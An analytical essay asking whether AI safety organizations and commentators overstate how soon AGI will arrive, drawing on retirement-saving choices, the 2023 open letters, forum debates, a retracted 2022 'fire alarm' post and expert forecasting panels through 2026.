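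Skipping a pension also reveals little about when someone expects AGI. Americans generally can't withdraw from a 401(k) without a penalty until they are 59½, which for a 35-year-old means about 2051. The account would be equally useless to them if AI killed everyone in 2028 or in 2045. The choice is therefore evidence that someone expects AI to change everything within their career, which is a much weaker claim than AGI within a few years.

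The forum post *How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes multiplying what you would otherwise save by your estimate of the chance that transformative AI won't arrive before you retire. Suppose someone would normally save $500 a month and plans to retire around 2050. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast leaves about a 10% chance that AI as good as top experts will take more than 25 years, so under this rule the person would save about $50 a month. The expert forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) imply roughly a 60% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2050, which would raise the amount to about $300. Neither forecast justifies saving nothing, though some people may not bother to save $50 a month.

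The rule assumes that savings won't matter after transformative AI arrives, because everyone will be either dead or rich. The post acknowledges that this could be wrong, since governments might not support people who lose their jobs and investments might grow very quickly. Anyone who expects AI to take their job soon may therefore have reason to save more. One student in the comments plans to buy shares in AI companies as soon as they have any money. In another discussion, a commenter puts as much as possible into retirement accounts because they think the tax savings probably outweigh the 10% penalty for early withdrawal. People with equally short timelines can save nothing or save a lot, depending on whether they expect to survive and what they think money will be worth.

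*No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) describes a conversation at a party in London in the summer of 2022. An alignment researcher told Tobes that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The title overstates his claim, since the minimum is still a pension. Tobes was writing from memory more than a year later, and didn't name the researcher or the organization. But the researcher was chatting privately in a kitchen, months before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, and had little to gain from exaggerating, so his remark is better evidence of sincerity than an interview with a national magazine.

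However, Tobes spent the next few weeks wondering whether to put less into their own pension. If one conversation can do that, working every day with people who have all given up on retirement could do much more. The story is evidence against deliberate exaggeration, but it also shows how a sincere belief could spread through an office without anyone checking the arguments for it.

Tobes later organized an event on AI governance and asked the roughly 70 attendees to place notes on a chart showing when they expected AGI and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Most notes clustered around 20 years and a 25% chance, and the second-largest cluster was around seven years and 75%. The speakers came from government, think tanks and universities, so this wasn't a survey of safety organizations, and people could see each other's answers. But it suggests that in June 2023 people interested in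 AI risk didn't usually have very short timelines.

An organization's plans would be a better test of its beliefs than its president's pension. A group that expects AGI within two years has little use for a ten-year lease or an endowment. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, says in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that professionals in the field already hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. He isn't certain, because it is hard to know everything they are working on. If he is right, organizations mostly act on the timelines they talk about, although a group can sensibly prepare for early AGI while thinking it unlikely.

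### Statements without a date

The two best-known public warnings of 2023 didn't say when AGI would arrive. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. It collected more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

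Neither warning gave a date, even though an organization could have profited from a frightening one. But this is only weak evidence of restraint, because leaving out the date also made it easier to collect signatures. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2060 could both sign. It also made the warnings impossible to disprove in any particular year.

It also didn't stop people from concluding that timelines were short. Later in 2023, a researcher whose own timelines were longer than ten years wrote that most colleagues outside the field had got that impression. The researcher feared that by 2028 AI would have brought many benefits and some ordinary harms but no extinction, and that the alarm of 2023 would "look a bit silly". People would remember it as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report whose warnings of collapse many came to regard as a false alarm.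 The most dangerous period might only just be starting by then, but politicians who had spoken up once would be reluctant to risk embarrassment again.

The researcher's main advice was to say explicitly that dangerous AI might well be more than a decade away, but that the work would take a long time and so had to start now. The researcher also recommended working with people focused on present harms such as bias and misinformation, because those people would probably look right in 2028.

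One reply was that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. The researcher thought this was a plausible and strong objection. Someone else disagreed, arguing that people who benefit from AI every day will conclude it is harmless and blame those who warned about it for trying to slow it down.

By March 2026, the second reply looked better. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote that people had started using AI for work, school and planning birthday parties, and had stopped talking about the end of the world. This is an impression, not a measurement, and Coxon's resignation that September brought the subject back. But the Centre's account suggests that people can lose interest in a warning before any predicted date passes.

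Leaders of safety organizations have become more specific since 2023. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Wong in 2025 that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". That puts the date at summer 2027, but without a clear milestone, it will be hard to check the forecast or hold him to it. A model that people *could* lose control over may look just like one they couldn't, so Tegmark's supporters and critics might still disagree in 2028 about whether he was right.

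The head of PauseAI US thinks campaigners should talk less about timelines. She argues that the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that a pause is a good idea whether AGI is one year away or ten. New forecasts therefore rarely change what anyone should do. She has seen people abandon projects that would have had the most impact in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which turned out to be worse. She also says that talking about timelines frightens newcomers without helping them act, and leads everyone else to quibble over the forecast.

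This complicates the charge that incentives drive short-timeline messaging. Campaigns should have the most to gain from urgency, yet this campaign leader thinks precise dates put off potential recruits. But she doesn't tell people that AGI is further away than they think. Saying it is "too close" conveys nearly as much urgency as naming a year, and nobody can prove it wrong.

A critic replied that most people who will make important decisions about AI don't yet believe that powerful systems could arrive this decade, and that careful forecasts have helped persuade some of them, including people in government. The critic added that forecasting models sometimes give later dates than people at AI companies and Bay Area parties do. If so, publishing a forecast can reduce exaggeration.

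Ord would keep the forecasts but drop the single year. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. He says most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. A clever official given a proper explanation of Kokotajlo's earlier forecast would probably conclude that AGI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord considers this a better summary than "four years".

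Ord also points out that two people with the same forecast can sound as if they disagree. One says AI could transform the world within a few years, and the other says it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true under Ord's forecast. Whether an organization is willing to say both is evidence about what it believes. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions and has moved its medians in both directions, which suggests that it isn't running a scare campaign. An organization that only says "within a few years" could have the same forecast, but its audience can't tell.

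### The argument for saying "near"

People in the field have sometimes argued openly for sounding more certain than they are. In an online discussion, someone who doubted that AGI was near wasn't sure whether to publish their reasons, because researchers might use a list of what AI still can't do to decide what to work on next. If many doubters keep quiet for this reason, the public arguments will make AGI look closer than the field as a whole believes, even if everyone who speaks is honest. Another participant thought publishing carried little danger, since researchers usually know what the obstacles are but not how to overcome them.

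A third participant argued that people can convey only one simple idea to the public. If that idea is "AGI is near", more people will work on safety, which is worthwhile even if AGI turns out to be distant, though some will harm their reputations, mental health or savings. If it is "AGI is not near", they will put the work off. The participant concluded that people should speak as if AGI were near unless they have extremely strong evidence against it. When challenged, the participant said that "AGI is probably near" would be better, but that audiences drop "probably", and it is safer for them to hear "near" than "not near".

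Suppose preparing for an AGI that doesn't come does 1 unit of harm, and being unprepared for one that does come does 20. If the audience can only hear "near" or "not near", saying "near" leads to less expected harm whenever the chance of near arrival is above about 5%. If being unprepared does only 3 units of harm, the threshold rises to 25%.

Under this policy, someone who puts the chance at 6% says the same thing as someone who puts it at 90%. Listeners learn only that the speaker's estimate is above the threshold, and they don't know what the threshold is. Once they realize this, they should mostly ignore the message, even when the speaker's estimate is 90%.

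The participant got little support. One critic, who called the advice "epistemic defection", agreed that the general public often hears "a good chance" as "will happen", but argued that the people who can tell the difference matter most, and that pretending to know the date makes a speaker look untrustworthy to them. Another said the original question was about how people in the field should talk to one another, where accuracy matters more than persuasion. The participant admitted missing that but stood by the argument about the public.

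Someone in a separate discussion described a similar temptation to exaggerate to politicians, who are less likely to act strongly against something decades away. This person didn't recommend doing so, and worried that if the AI boom ended in a crash, the field's association with imminent AGI could irreversibly damage its credibility.

These discussions are the closest thing here to a written case for exaggeration, but they don't quite support the incentive charge. The argument for saying "near" was about protecting the public, not raising money, and it came from one person in a comment thread, not from an organization's communications plan. Listeners still have reason to worry, because exaggeration is just as misleading when the motives are good.

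### The fire alarm of 2022

*It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) was a response to a week of alarming new research papers that April, including one on Google's language model PaLM. Its author wanted leaders of the effective altruism (EA) movement to switch to advocacy among AI experts, with the aim of restricting access to computing power. The post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. An earlier version, which one commenter quoted, had called a fast takeoff "quite likely" and given two to five years.

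The author dismissed the risk of crying wolf, predicting that within three years AI would change society so obviously that people would credit the warning anyway. "Crying wolf is always a thing," a commenter replied, arguing that plenty of technologies change society and that this is very different from a 30% chance of catastrophe. The commenter also complained that the post didn't name any event that could show it was wrong.

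Others were more worried about what would happen if people listened. Someone who spent time around the movement's leaders feared that the movement would "spend our chips" without a plan and lose its ability to think carefully. Another commenter expected governments to rush out badly targeted bans and shift power from researchers to agencies that effective altruists did not control. After reading this and other comments, the author withdrew the call on 10 April. The author described the post as rash and ill-conceived and told readers to trust the author's opinions less in future, but still stood by the probability.

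The episode supports part of the long-run defence, since members of the field objected within days to a message that might waste the field's credibility, and the author listened. But the author was an individual on a forum who had no donors to please and could retract the post by editing it. A retraction would be much harder for an organization that had built a fundraising campaign around a date. The objections that changed the author's mind also concerned harm to the whole field and to public policy, and a selfish organization could ignore such harm.

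The retraction may even have been a mistake. About three years later, a commenter wrote that the post had been right, its critics had been wrong, and sceptics who bet against it had lost. The same commenter said that ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction, but it came out more than seven months after. Another commenter noted that AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics tests in one such bet, but not its two real-world tests. The forecast's three-to-seven-year window runs until April 2029, so it could still turn out right or wrong.

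The comments also show that the field's prominent forecasts were later at the time. One commenter cited Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy and whom the author had suggested as the person to raise the alarm. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. The commenter said that most of the AI safety establishment had similar timelines, which roughly matched a 2015 survey of machine-learning researchers. Safety organizations already had a financial reason to sound urgent in 2022, so that reason alone can't explain why so many of their forecasts have since moved decades earlier. ChatGPT may have increased the rewards for sounding urgent, but it also gave people a good reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

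### Comparison with other forecasters

If safety organizations exaggerate, their forecasts should be earlier than those of equally well-informed people who gain nothing from urgency. A rough comparison is possible with the Forecasting Research Institute's large panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings.

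In April and May 2026, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count, an AI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as a human, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

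Quoting "2050" by itself makes the experts sound more confident than they were, because it leaves out the 20% chance they gave to no AGI this century. Multiplying the figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only by the late 2050s. These numbers are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions.

| Forecast | Milestone | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
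| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that affordable AGI is on sale | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | Median about mid-2029 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | TED-AI | Median about mid-2033 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
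| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The fairest comparison for the panel's 2050 is with the TED-AI medians from April. The AI Futures Project's 2027 is a less fair one, because a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to replace researchers at an AI company, and could do so before anyone can buy it. That forecast and the panel's are also six months apart, and METR's report on Anthropic came out between them. TED-AI is harder than the panel's milestone in one respect, because it has to match the best experts and not just the 90th percentile, but easier in others, because it doesn't need to be on sale, cheap or obvious to a panel. These differences might explain a gap of several years, but probably not one of more than twenty.

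The expert panel may be underestimating progress, so an early date from a safety organization isn't good evidence of exaggeration just because the panel's date is later. The institute also asked the panel about the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of what the median expert expected over eight months. Todd found that older forecasts also tended to underestimate progress.

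The panel's members don't need to raise money from fear of AI, but they also have little reason to get AGI's date right, since many will have retired before anyone can score them. The wording of the question may matter too, because it asks about the panel's future agreement. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the project, corrects the institute's reporting of an earlier question that also asked people to predict other people's judgements.

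Since then, several forecasters outside the safety organizations have moved their timelines closer to those organizations' timelines. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who now think superintelligence could arrive in 2027, including the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel previously gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence, a harder milestone, by 2030.

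Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks these updates are in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He says anyone who gives no real chance of superintelligence in 2027 is making a clear mistake, and so is anyone whose plans would fail if it took longer. Newsletter writers and podcasters want attention as much as campaigns do, so they have the incentive too. But Mowshowitz publicly gave lower odds than the AI Futures Project, even though agreeing with it would have made a more dramatic story.

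These updates are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because many of the forecasters were responding to the same METR report. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic were progressing at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If the true figure is near 1.3, many of the people who shortened their timelines in November will have made the same mistake, whether or not they had anything to gain from it.
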